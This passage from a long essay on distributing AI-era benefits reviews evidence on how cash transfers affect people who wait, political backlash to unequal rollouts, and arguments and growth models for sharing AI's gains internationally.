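Wiebe's *Reanalysis of Egger et al 2022* confirmed the main results but found that most of the gains to non-recipients went to ineligible households, the better-off families without thatched roofs. Poor households in villages that hadn't been chosen, who were most like people waiting for a later payment, gained less. The average gain of 13 percent therefore probably understates how hard the wait was for them. However, GiveDirectly reports no significant negative effects on non-recipients, which is consistent with Baseler and colleagues' finding about eligibility rules.

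Baseler and colleagues found almost no change in non-recipients' consumption across other experiments, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that most programs put much less money into an area. Another is that many experiments compare non-recipients with people in nearby unpaid villages, which understates the benefit if those villages gain too. In the Kenyan study area, the average household had seven other villages within two kilometers, and the effects depended mainly on how much money had arrived within that distance.

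In Haushofer and Shapiro's earlier trial, by contrast, neighbors may have become poorer. After three years, recipients were further ahead of their neighbors than of people in villages where no one was paid, which suggests that the neighbors were spending about $29 a month less than they would have without the program. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) treats this as a real negative spillover. That reading assumes the three groups were alike at the start, an assumption the Center for Global Development questioned.

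Even if the loss was real, a distributor can't assume that everyone who waits would suffer the same loss. A World Bank post criticizes an attempt to extend the estimated loss to the area's whole population. The trial paid only some of the eligible households, and the effect on neighbors could be quite different if a program paid more people or chose them differently.

### Idle shops or open markets?

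*Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers* (Kim and VanVuren, 2026) builds a model to compare two explanations for how these villages absorbed so much money with hardly any inflation.

Local businesses have spare capacity. A grain miller may have only a few customers a day but must stay at the mill because they could come at any time. If twice as many came, the miller could grind twice as much grain without working longer hours or charging more. In the Kenyan study, the average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour.

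The other explanation is trade. If people can easily buy from the next town, local shops can't raise their prices much, and goods from outside meet the extra demand. Much of the money then leaves the village, so villagers who received nothing earn less from it.

Each explanation would lead a distributor to a different order:

| | If spare capacity keeps prices down | If outside trade keeps prices down |
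|---|---|---|
| Where to pay first | Isolated villages with too few customers | Villages with good links to markets |
| How to use a fixed budget | Smaller payments in many villages at once | Larger payments in a few villages at a time |
| What would make prices rise | Payments too large for local businesses to absorb | Payments in so many places that outside supply runs short |

Kim and VanVuren tell the explanations apart by comparing how much a payment raises a village's consumption with how much it raises the village's income. The two rise together if idle shops meet the demand, but if outside suppliers meet it, consumption rises and local income changes much less.

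Researchers fitted the model to data from a part of Malawi where GiveDirectly is giving about $550 to every adult in randomly chosen areas. Observers secretly watched businesses there and found that owners spent 71 percent of their time idle or waiting for customers. The area also buys a lot from outside, but the model's results depend mostly on this spare capacity. The model predicts no inflation and a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.5, lower than in Kenya because more of the money is spent outside the area. The experiment's results aren't available yet, so this forecast could be wrong.

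Part of the range comes from how much people change their work. In the model, households spend less time farming and more time minding shops because they hope to attract some of the new customers. Total sales depend on how much people want to buy, so the extra hours mostly move customers from one shop to another while farm output falls. If people can't switch quickly, perhaps because they have already planted a field, less output is lost and the multiplier is closer to 1.5.

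Kim and VanVuren also looked for the best way to spend the experiment's budget. Giving all the money to one area in very large payments produced the highest total output, but only slightly more than the alternatives. Spreading the money as widely as possible produced the highest wellbeing, because a household's first dollars do more good than its last.

That seems to favor small payments to everyone over large payments to villages in turn. But in the model, a household can't use a large payment to become more productive by buying a sewing machine or opening a better shop. Enabling such investments was the main reason for large payments in the Kenyan basic income experiment. The model also assumes that world markets fix the price of farm goods, so it couldn't predict a rise in local egg prices like the one in the Philippines, however large the payments were.

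Spare capacity would also run out if payments kept growing. A shop that is busy 29 percent of the time can serve at most about three and a half times as many customers. Suppose a distributor began with payments worth 70 percent of a household's yearly consumption, as in Malawi, and doubled them every year. By the third year, people would have nearly four times as much to spend as they did before the payments began. Local businesses couldn't meet all that demand, so the distributor would have to bring in goods from elsewhere or accept higher prices for everyone, including people still waiting.

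### Is waiting different from being left out?

None of these experiments shows how people feel when they have a firm date for their own payment. The girls in Malawi and the households in Kenya had no such promise. If their distress came partly from believing they would never receive what their neighbors had, a date could remove much of it. A date would help less if they were distressed about having less in the meantime.

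Promising people a payment date does little to help them with higher prices while they wait. A family with a payment due in two years still has to buy food this year, and people this poor usually can't borrow against the promise. Egger and colleagues knew of no borrowing against GiveDirectly's payments, even among people who had already registered and typically waited about seven weeks for the first small one. Research on stimulus payments in the United States also found that people didn't change their spending before the money arrived. Recipients' neighbors gain whether or not they have been promised a payment, because shopkeepers earn more when their customers have money.

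A distributor could therefore handle these problems separately. It could publish the order and the dates, pay all the equally poor households in a village at the same time, and watch food prices in the places it hadn't reached. If prices rose there, it could send food or a small early payment to families with young children. It could also spread the first villages across a region so that more of the waiting villages could sell to people who had been paid, though those still waiting would also see more of what their neighbors had received.

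We have the least evidence about the kind of distribution AI might make possible. These studies took place in poor rural areas, where non-recipients could earn money by selling goods and services to recipients. If automated suppliers met most of the new demand, that benefit would shrink. The money in Kenya also came from foreign donors and was tiny compared with the national economy, so the results don't show what happens when a government taxes some regions to pay others, or pays a large part of the country at once.

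A fairly cheap experiment could test whether knowing the payment date helps people who are waiting. A charity that already planned to pay villages over several years could tell some of those waiting exactly when their turn would come, tell others only that it hoped to reach them, and survey both groups before any money arrived. The charity would need to be sure it could keep its promises, because people who had bought land or taken on debt expecting a payment could end up worse off than if nobody had given them a date.

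## Does an unequal rollout cause political backlash?

Besides feeling poorer, people who are still waiting can protest, refuse to cooperate or vote out the government that chose the recipients. Any of these could end a program before it reaches them. The clearest warning comes from Indonesia, where in 2005 the government began paying about $10 a month to 19.2 million households.

### Anger over the list in Indonesia

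Officials worked with neighborhood leaders to draw up lists of candidates, then scored the candidates with a proxy means test. The process missed nearly half of the poor. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Targeting the Poor* (2012) that people protested about who was on the lists. Some village leaders resigned rather than defend them, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

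The damage may have gone beyond protests. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, found that paying the wrong people led to more crime and less participation in community groups. But the mistakes weren't spread randomly across villages, so bad local administration might have caused both the inaccurate recipient lists and the rise in crime.

Cash programs don't usually seem to increase crime. Cisneros cites five studies as part of growing evidence that payments with conditions may reduce it. If Indonesia's program did increase crime, the errors are more likely the cause than the money.

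Correcting a list of recipients can also cause backlash. Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why* reports that Indonesian officials later began checking 12 million recipients of a newer program and removed 1.9 million of them. Protests followed, especially from people who believed the system had made a mistake or someone had accused them unfairly. The post also mentions local reports of jealousy, so some of the anger might have remained even if the list had been perfect.

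### Letting neighbors choose

Alatas and colleagues tested whether a different way of choosing recipients would cause less anger. Working with Indonesia's statistics office in 640 neighborhoods, they offered a single payment of about $3 and randomly assigned each neighborhood one of three methods. In a third of the neighborhoods, officials used a proxy means test formula. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents ranked the households, and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom. Staff posted each list publicly next to a comment box.

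| Outcome | Formula | Residents' ranking | Ranking, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out, judged by consumption | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the box, per neighborhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighborhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Households that wanted to add someone poor to the list | 57% | 38% | 59% |
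| Cost per neighborhood, without residents' time | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The formula was slightly more accurate by the government's measure, though residents did at least as well at finding the very poorest. Residents also defined poverty differently. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. Their rankings matched people's descriptions of their own circumstances better than the formula's did, so some of the rankings the government would call errors reflected judgments that residents shared.

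People's satisfaction doesn't seem to have depended on attending the meeting. In half of the neighborhoods that held meetings, the researchers invited only local leaders. There, 18 percent of households attended, compared with 48 percent in the other half, but people were just as satisfied. The leaders didn't use their power to help themselves. They and their relatives were less likely to receive money when residents chose the recipients than when the formula did. The leaders might have behaved differently if much more than $3 had been at stake.

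Checking the residents' ranking with a formula removed much of the goodwill. Complaints still fell, but households were about as dissatisfied as with the formula alone. An AI that asked villagers for their views and then overrode them could get the same reaction.

But residents can only rank people they know, and they get tired. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons, and residents made more errors as the meetings went on. A distributor could therefore use data to divide money among villages and let residents choose recipients within each one. In the experiment, the government similarly decided in advance how many households to pay in each neighborhood.

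### Do recipients reward the government?

A government might accept some anger from people who are waiting if it gained more votes from the people it paid. That would also give it a reason to choose the order for political advantage.

The best evidence of such a reward comes from Uruguay. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) studies a temporary program that a new left-wing government ran from 2005 to 2007. The program paid nearly a tenth of the country's households about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant household reported earning. A formula scored the applicants, and only those below a cutoff received the money. Households just above and just below the cutoff were nearly identical, so the researchers could compare them almost as if a lottery had decided who was paid.

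In a survey of 1,942 of these households about 18 months after the program began, around 91 percent of those that qualified supported the government over its predecessor, compared with around 77 percent of those that didn't. The gap was 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, and it was still 8 to 12 points a few months after the program ended. But some former recipients were still getting a food card that other households had not yet received, so the later gap is weaker evidence that gratitude lasts than it first appears.

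We also can't tell from the gap alone whether recipients came to like the government more or rejected applicants came to like it less. No national election took place in those years, so we don't know how either group would have voted.

Mexico's Progresa program came closer to testing the order of payment, because everyone in the experiment eventually received money. The program began paying poor families in 320 randomly chosen villages in September 1998 and made 186 others wait until January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, the early villages had been in the program for 21 months and the late villages for six. De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* found that turnout was about 5 percentage points higher in precincts with early villages. The ruling party's votes, as a share of all adults, were 3.7 percentage points higher there, while support for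 the opposition hardly differed.

These findings relied on faulty data. Mexico reports election results by precinct, and De La O had matched villages to precincts by name, although the census and electoral offices often used different names for the same village. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, corrected the data and found no effect on support for the ruling party. The effect on turnout was also no longer significant once villages were matched by their coordinates. In an appendix, they show that matching by name had put a town of more than 100,000 people into a precinct whose six actual villages had 97 residents in total. The population figures were wrong for 71 percent of the precincts.

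Imai and colleagues also ran their own large experiment with a Mexican health insurance program and again found no effect on votes for the ruling party. In one additional check, they estimated the effect at −0.2 points, with a margin of error of almost four points, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

In Uganda, grant recipients became slightly less supportive of the government. *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) studied a program that invited groups of young people to apply for money to start a trade. A lottery chose 265 of 535 eligible groups to receive grants of about $380 per member, roughly a year's income. Four years later, members of the winning groups were earning 38 percent more than those in the losing groups. Yet they were 4 percentage points less likely to say they had voted for the president in 2011, and the share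 who had joined or worked for an opposition party rose from about 4 percent to 7 percent.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a secure income depend less on favors from the ruling party and can support whomever they like. They hadn't planned to study politics when they designed the experiment, so the result could easily be a fluke. In the version published in 2018, they describe the increase in opposition support as slight.

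Of these three studies, only the Uruguayan one still shows recipients rewarding a government, and it measured opinions instead of votes. Schober's *Conditional Cash Transfers, Resources, and Political Participation in Latin America* describes the findings from the wider region as mixed. This may be partly because voters don't always know whom to credit. Uruguay's government heavily publicized its program as its own, while Progresa's materials for recipients stated that the payments had nothing to do with any party or candidate.

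In the United States in the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration gave unemployed people government jobs, while the Public Works Administration subsidized jobs at private companies. *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* finds that only the first program won votes for the Democrats, who had created both. If AI's benefits reached people mainly through lower prices, a government might get little credit for them, even if it had done a lot to lower those prices.

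### Do the people left out punish it?

The same studies show little sign that people who missed out punished the government. In Uganda, 88 percent of the people who lost the lottery said they had voted for the president, a slightly higher share than among the winners. In Uruguay, even the rejected applicants strongly preferred the new government to the old one. Neither study can show what these people would have thought without the program, so they may have felt some resentment, but not enough to turn them against the government.

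Taking money away seems more likely to cause a backlash than making people wait for it. Baumgartner reports in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* that when Brazil expanded its benefits, turnout rose but the government gained little lasting support. People who lost benefits appear to have punished the government at the polls. A distributor that starts quickly with a rough list of recipients may therefore face a backlash when it later removes those who are ineligible. It would be safer to start with a short list and add to it.

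Broken promises may also cause backlash. Before Tanzania's 2005 election, the ruling party promised to expand secondary schooling. *The Contingent Electoral Impacts of Programmatic Policies* estimates that the policy raised the party's vote share by 2 points that year but lowered it by 1.4 points in 2010, after the expansion had begun. By 2015 it had no clear effect. Habyarimana (2020), a working paper on the same policy, argues that politicians tend to promise more than their states can deliver and that voters learn from the shortfall. Cash payments differ from schooling, but a distributor that publishes a payment schedule could face a similar reaction if it falls behind. Published dates may reassure people who are waiting, but they also make late payments obvious.

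The Progresa results are weaker evidence about how people react to waiting than they seem, because the government kept quiet about the experiment. According to De La O, officials knew that delaying payments to eligible villages was politically sensitive, and they waited until December 2000, five months after the election, to publicize the evaluation. The press then criticized it on ethical and budgetary grounds. People in the later villages may not have known that they were waiting because of a lottery. No government could hide the order of a program meant to reach the whole country.

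### Does serving only the poor shrink the budget?

A program can also lose support slowly, without protest. In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that countries redistribute less when they aim benefits only at the poor. Middle-class voters who receive nothing have little reason to defend the budget, so it stays small. If they receive benefits too, they may vote for a budget large enough that the poor get more in total, even with a smaller share.

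In the four-person example, the AI spends its first $3,000 under the utilitarian rule so that A and B gain $1,000 each. If it had to give C and D the same amount, it would need $5,000 in total. Including everyone would therefore help A and B more only if it increased the budget by more than two thirds. For A to do better than under leximin, the budget would have to be more than two and a half times as large.

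Korpi and Palme based their claim on a small number of rich countries in the 1980s, and later research has weakened it. The political scientist Lane Kenworthy found that the pattern faded in newer data. *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist, 2013) added more countries and found that those with more targeted benefits no longer clearly redistributed less. Countries that spent more still tended to redistribute more, but targeting didn't seem to keep spending low. The original pattern may have had other causes. Strong unions, for example, might lead a country to have both generous budgets and benefits for everyone.

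The argument also concerns people who will never qualify, whereas an order of distribution only makes some people wait. C would start to receive money in year 4 and D in year 7, so both would lose future payments if voters ended the program in year 2. Nobody has tested whether people defend a program as strongly when they have only been promised a payment as when they already receive one. Tanzania's ruling party gained votes from a promise, but only until people could compare the promise with the results.

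Korpi and Palme's argument applies most directly to a program funded by taxes, because C and D can vote to cut those taxes. Voters couldn't as easily shrink a fund that owned shares in AI companies, but they could still vote to change who received its money.

### Opposition in the United States

Much of the organized opposition to cash programs in the United States comes from people who object to the payments themselves. By the end of 2024, at least four states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota) had banned cities and counties from running guaranteed income programs. Supporters of the bans mostly argued that paying people without requiring them to work would make them dependent on the government.

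The dispute over cash payments in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, was partly about who would be paid. In 2024 the county planned to give $500 a month for 18 months to about 1,900 low-income households, chosen by lottery from more than 80,000 applicants. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued, arguing that the payments were an unconstitutional gift of public money and that choosing recipients by lottery was arbitrary and denied Texans equal treatment. The Texas Supreme Court stopped the program before the first payments went out.

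The lottery was easy to attack because more than 97 percent of the applicants would have received nothing, and the county had no plan to reach them later. The objection would have been weaker if the lottery had only decided who was paid first. Paxton's other argument would still have applied, because an unconditional payment to every applicant could also have counted as a gift. The state brought the lawsuit, not the applicants who had lost the lottery.

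Polls on universal payments help separate objections to the order of a rollout from objections to the benefit itself, because a payment that goes to everyone at once has no order to resent. In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the federal government should give every adult citizen $1,000 a month. Fifty-four percent opposed the idea and 45 percent supported it. The opponents must have had reasons other than waiting behind the poor, such as the cost or a belief that people should work for their income.

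In a poll published by Gallup and Northeastern University in 2018, 48 percent of respondents supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. About four in five of these supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to fund it through higher taxes, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. So a dividend paid by AI companies might be more popular than the same payment funded by income taxes. The poll predates ChatGPT, however, and people may answer differently now that AI affects their own work.

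Receiving money doesn't seem to change people's politics much. David Broockman and other researchers found that the payments in the OpenResearch experiment had little effect on recipients' political attitudes or participation. The money came from nonprofits, so recipients had no politician to credit for it. Still, a distributor probably can't count on early recipients to campaign for everyone else to get their turn.

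### Errors, secrecy and favoritism

A distributor needs to know why people are angry, because the remedies differ. A more accurate list of recipients, especially with a quick way to appeal, might satisfy someone who is angry that a richer neighbor was paid first, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks nobody should be paid without working. When residents in Indonesia chose the recipients themselves, complaints fell by more than half, even though most of their neighbors still received no money. This suggests that people did not mainly resent the poor for being served first.

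Publishing the rule can help people see that officials followed it, but it can also help applicants cheat. If families knew that a model based on phone records gave priority to people who made few calls, some would make fewer calls. To prevent cheating, Uruguay's government kept its formula secret until the program ended, then put it on a public website. Officials followed the formula almost perfectly while it was secret, paying nearly everyone below the cutoff and almost nobody above it. Rejected applicants continued to support the government, which suggests that people can tolerate a secret formula for a while. They might be less patient if they saw officials' relatives being paid first, or if a private company ran the formula and never had to publish it.

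## Should the countries that build the AI benefit first?

A government that fears backlash has a reason to share AI's benefits at home, but people in other countries can't vote it out. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, and most of the world's poorest people live elsewhere. Suppose D lives in the country that built the AI, while A, B and C live abroad. None of the rules compared so far would move D up the order for that reason, though many voters would.

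### Does everyone have a claim?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. An opportunity to benefit does not satisfy this claim, so a free AI tutor would not be enough for a child who has no electricity. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind.)

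This rules out one country keeping the benefits to itself but allows that country to benefit first, as long as everyone else later receives something significant. The five arguments behind the claim are more informative about the order, and they don't all support the same one.

One argument is that people have human rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education, and technology is often the best available way to provide them. People who lack these goods therefore come first, wherever they live, so A comes before D. But once everyone has them, nobody has a further claim under this argument, as with the sufficiency principle. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that the standard can rise. If AI makes much better health care easy to provide, people may come to have a right to it.

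Beneficence has no such limit. Most people would agree that if we can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, we ought to do it. This principle asks less of us than utilitarianism does, but like utilitarianism it usually puts the poorest first. Critics can reply that building advanced AI costs its developers a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should compare the cost with the gain, which could be vast. That won't satisfy someone who thinks there is a limit to what morality can ask of anyone, however much others would gain.

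Nobody chooses where they are born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, technology should help those with the worst prospects first, for as long as the unfairness lasts. The same reasoning applies within rich countries, so a child born into a poor family in D's country would also have a claim to priority.

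The argument from shared knowledge supports a different order. AI systems depend on centuries of mathematics, on publicly funded schools and laboratories, and on text and images that millions of people made. Those people deserve something in return. Since nobody can trace each contribution, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that the practical answer is to benefit everyone. This is a better argument for equal shares than for starting with the poorest. If we could measure contributions, it might even favor D's country, whose taxpayers funded much of the research.

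Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is unjust. Its rules often shelter industries in rich countries, for example, and let corrupt leaders sell their countries' natural resources. AI companies profit from this economy, so they share the responsibility for correcting it. The people the economy has harmed most would come first, and they are not always the poorest. Someone who mines metals for computer chips might come before a poorer farmer whom world trade barely affects.

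Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept another, so the general claim is fairly robust. The case for putting A ahead of D is less robust, because the argument from shared knowledge doesn't support it.

### Inventors and fellow citizens

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

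Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors deserve a fair return. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, but it also protects the material interests of authors. They reject a right to exclusive benefit, since it is hard to explain how one person's invention could oblige everyone else to go without. The seat belt is an easy case because Volvo could give away the design and still earn money from cars, whereas a company that sells only AI can't give all of it away and keep building more.

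Even if inventors had a strong claim to benefit first, it would do little for D. The claim would belong to the company's staff and investors, and most people in D's country are neither.

A better reason for putting D first is that governments have special duties to their residents, who pay them taxes and must obey their laws. On one common view, A's government is responsible for A, and other countries have to step in only if it fails. But the government of a very poor country can't hand out AI benefits it doesn't have, so the duty would soon pass to countries that have them.

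Partiality can also be a matter of degree. Suppose D's government controls the AI and follows the utilitarian rule, but counts D's wellbeing ten times as much as anyone else's. A and B are so much poorer than D that they still receive all of the first $3,000. But D now receives something in year 2 instead of year 7, and C, who has a fifth of D's income, waits until year 6 instead of year 4. To put D ahead of A in year 1, the government would have to count D's wellbeing more than 40 times as much as A's. Moderate partiality therefore pushes back people like C the most, who are neither desperately poor nor citizens of the country in charge.

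### Who got the vaccines first?

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how far governments will go to favor their own residents. In 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX, a program to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries. It planned to supply countries in proportion to population until each could vaccinate 20 percent of its people, and only then to consider need.

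Rich countries supported COVAX but also bought directly from manufacturers, and several ordered enough to vaccinate their whole populations more than once. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, in late February 2021. That spring India, which was supposed to make many of COVAX's doses, held back exports as infections surged at home. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. By then fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were giving third doses.

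Israel developed none of the early Covid-19 vaccines, but it signed contracts quickly and vaccinated its people faster than Britain or Germany, which had each helped develop one. If AI's benefits followed the same pattern, rich countries that hadn't built the AI could still receive them long before poor countries did.

Governments were justified in favoring their own residents to some extent during the COVID-19 pandemic, because exporting vaccines while their own hospitals were overflowing would have failed those residents. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed that a government could keep doses until COVID-19 was no deadlier for its residents than a bad flu season, and would then have to share them. Under this rule, third doses for healthy young adults would usually have come after first doses for elderly people abroad. A similar rule for AI might let a government protect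 its own displaced workers from poverty before sending money abroad, but not make them rich before doing so.

COVAX's rule put population before need, as did the rule for dividing doses among US states. But the larger problem was that COVAX relied on countries that could bypass it. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes a similar pattern in other health agreements. Poorer countries share genetic resources with researchers but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in return. A promise to share AI's benefits would be worth more if it became binding before anyone knew how large those benefits were.

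Hoarding AI software would be harder to excuse than hoarding vaccines, because giving one country a copy doesn't leave less for another. The chips that run the software are more like vaccine doses, since two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

### What would ten years of delay cost?

Poorer countries waited months for vaccines and could wait years for AI to transform their economies. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates the welfare lost to this delay in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) sets out the mathematics.

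The model treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. If *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the number of workers, output is:

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

When machines do 40 percent of tasks, doubling the machinery raises output by only 32 percent, because there are no extra people to do the other tasks. The increase is 87 percent when machines do 90 percent of tasks, and 100 percent when they do everything. So as the automated share *f* rises, investment pays off better and growth speeds up. In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate everything, and their annual growth rises from 2 to 18 percent.

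Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. Firms in poorer countries have less reason to automate, because a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. These firms also face higher interest rates and less reliable electricity. If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, automation starts saving money in the poor country about ten years later.

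Coefficient Giving compares the result to a bicycle race. A rider who is 30 seconds behind the leader falls further behind in meters when both speed up on a descent. Similarly, an economy that is ten years ahead of another is about 1.2 times as rich if both grow at 2 percent, and about six times as rich if both grow at 18 percent. Latham-Proença isolates the effect of the delay by comparing the same poorer countries with and without the lag. Only the extra 16 points of growth from AI then matter:

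income without the lag / income with the lag = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

The ratio reaches this level in year 25 and then stops growing. The model covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income starts at $4,200. By year 25, their average income would be about $108,000 without the lag, $22,000 with it, and $7,800 with no boost from AI. So people in poorer countries would still gain a great deal from AI that arrived late, but they would miss most of the possible gain.

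Coefficient Giving estimates that each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion in today's money. That is roughly $7,900 for each person in these countries, or nearly two years of their current income. The welfare gains would grow as the adoption lag shrinks, so cutting it from five years to none would gain more than cutting it from ten years to five.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

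The same formula gives very different results if we change one assumption at a time. The table shows the income ratio once the gap stops widening.

| Assumption | Leading economies' final growth rate | Income without the lag, divided by income with it |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 18% | 4.95 |
| Lag of 20 years | 18% | 24.5 |
| Lag of 5 years | 18% | 2.2 |
| Machines take over three quarters of the tasks people do now | 12.1% | 2.7 |
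| Machines take over half of those tasks | 7.7% | 1.8 |
| AI adds one percentage point to growth | 3% | 1.1 |

The last row is closest to mainstream opinion. According to a footnote in the forum version of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, most mainstream economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 points a year. Coefficient Giving replies that people who expected rapid AI progress have been more accurate over the past five years. That is a good reason to take the central case seriously, but people who correctly forecast AI's abilities can still be wrong about economic growth.

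The 18 percent figure comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Each year in their fully automated economy, a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output, a tenth of the machinery wears out, and people invest 56 percent of output. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent. If people invested only a quarter of output, roughly the world's share today, growth would be 2.5 percent. Higher returns would probably raise investment, though how much is hard to say. A distributor that gave people far more to consume could also make growth slower than in the model.

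The ten-year lag is based partly on how earlier technologies spread. Economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Latham-Proença uses their data to estimate that slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones, and cellphones about eight years after. But many countries then used new technologies much less intensively than the leaders, and that gap has widened over time. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that much of the world never completed earlier transitions. Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. If poorer countries never fully automate, the model understates the problem.

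A more basic limitation is that the model measures output but not who owns the machines. If foreign companies owned the robots in Malawi, faster adoption could raise the country's output without benefiting Malawians much.

### Would poorer countries catch up quickly anyway?

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot, and an AI engineer might help run a chemical plant where human engineers are scarce. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends cheap, specialized tools that work by text message or voice call. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports the Bank's view that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. That would require their governments to rapidly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions, and weaknesses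 in these areas are many of the causes of the lag.

So far, richer countries have used AI more. *The Jagged Global Economy* compares adoption rates across countries and finds that a country's exposure to AI predicts adoption, but adds almost no predictive power after controlling for income and the share of white-collar jobs. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports that generative AI is more than three times as likely to expose jobs to automation in high-income countries. Workers in poorer countries may therefore face less disruption at first, but their economies would also gain less.

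Trade could help poorer countries catch up or hold them back. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI may reverse the gains these countries have made from world trade, because it tends to reduce the need for labor and natural resources. Coefficient Giving agrees that cheap labor will matter less but expects demand to grow for the minerals and energy that automation needs. Even if that demand grows, only countries with deposits would benefit directly.

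The gap might be brief on the way to abundance, depending on how growth unfolds. Coefficient Giving considers four possible futures. Growth might stay high everywhere and leave the gap as it is, or slow down in the leading countries and let the others catch up. The leaders might keep accelerating, which could give them lasting power over everyone else. Or poorer countries might grow faster than the leaders and close the gap. Coefficient Giving thinks the gap would be brief in this last future, but says this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, not from expensive machines.

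Even a complete catch-up would come too late for many people. A 60-year-old in Mali may not live another 25 years, and a child who goes hungry in the meantime can't have those years again.

### Computing power, access or money?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that countries could share. Each would reach different people first.

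| What countries share | Who benefits first | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training | AI developers in poorer countries | Countries depend less on foreign companies | Each resource is of limited use without the others |
| Access to AI systems | People and firms with electricity and internet | Nobody has to build their own system | Many of the poorest people are offline |
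| Money | Whoever receives the transfers | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Rich countries may not pay |

Sharing resources such as chips could help local developers build AI for their own languages and farming conditions. But chips are of little use without skilled people, who often move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. More developers could also mean more dangerous systems, or a faster race in which companies cut back on safety testing.

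Access is cheaper to provide, and market competition already spreads it widely. Yet about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. One study in sub-Saharan Africa found that 47 percent of city residents were online, compared with 12 percent of people in rural areas. Price is also a barrier. In early 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is nearly half of A's income. A company could charge less in poor countries, but some people in rich countries would pretend to live in poor ones.

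Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development action at UN Global Pulse, says that access to AI doesn't determine what people use it for. A system that could discover drugs might never be used on diseases that mainly affect poor countries, because there is little profit in them, so someone would have to pay for that work. She also notes that cheap smartphones have reached villages that still lack sanitation, so falling prices alone won't bring everything people need.

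Money is the best of the three for reaching A early, since A could spend it on food or medicine without going online. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Money sent to households also wouldn't do much to shorten the adoption lag, which depends on things like power plants and credit for firms. If Coefficient Giving's estimate is right, spending $1 trillion on those would pay for itself by shortening the lag about nine days. But Coefficient Giving doesn't yet know which policies would work, so the estimate justifies searching for them but not postponing cash for people who are hungry now.

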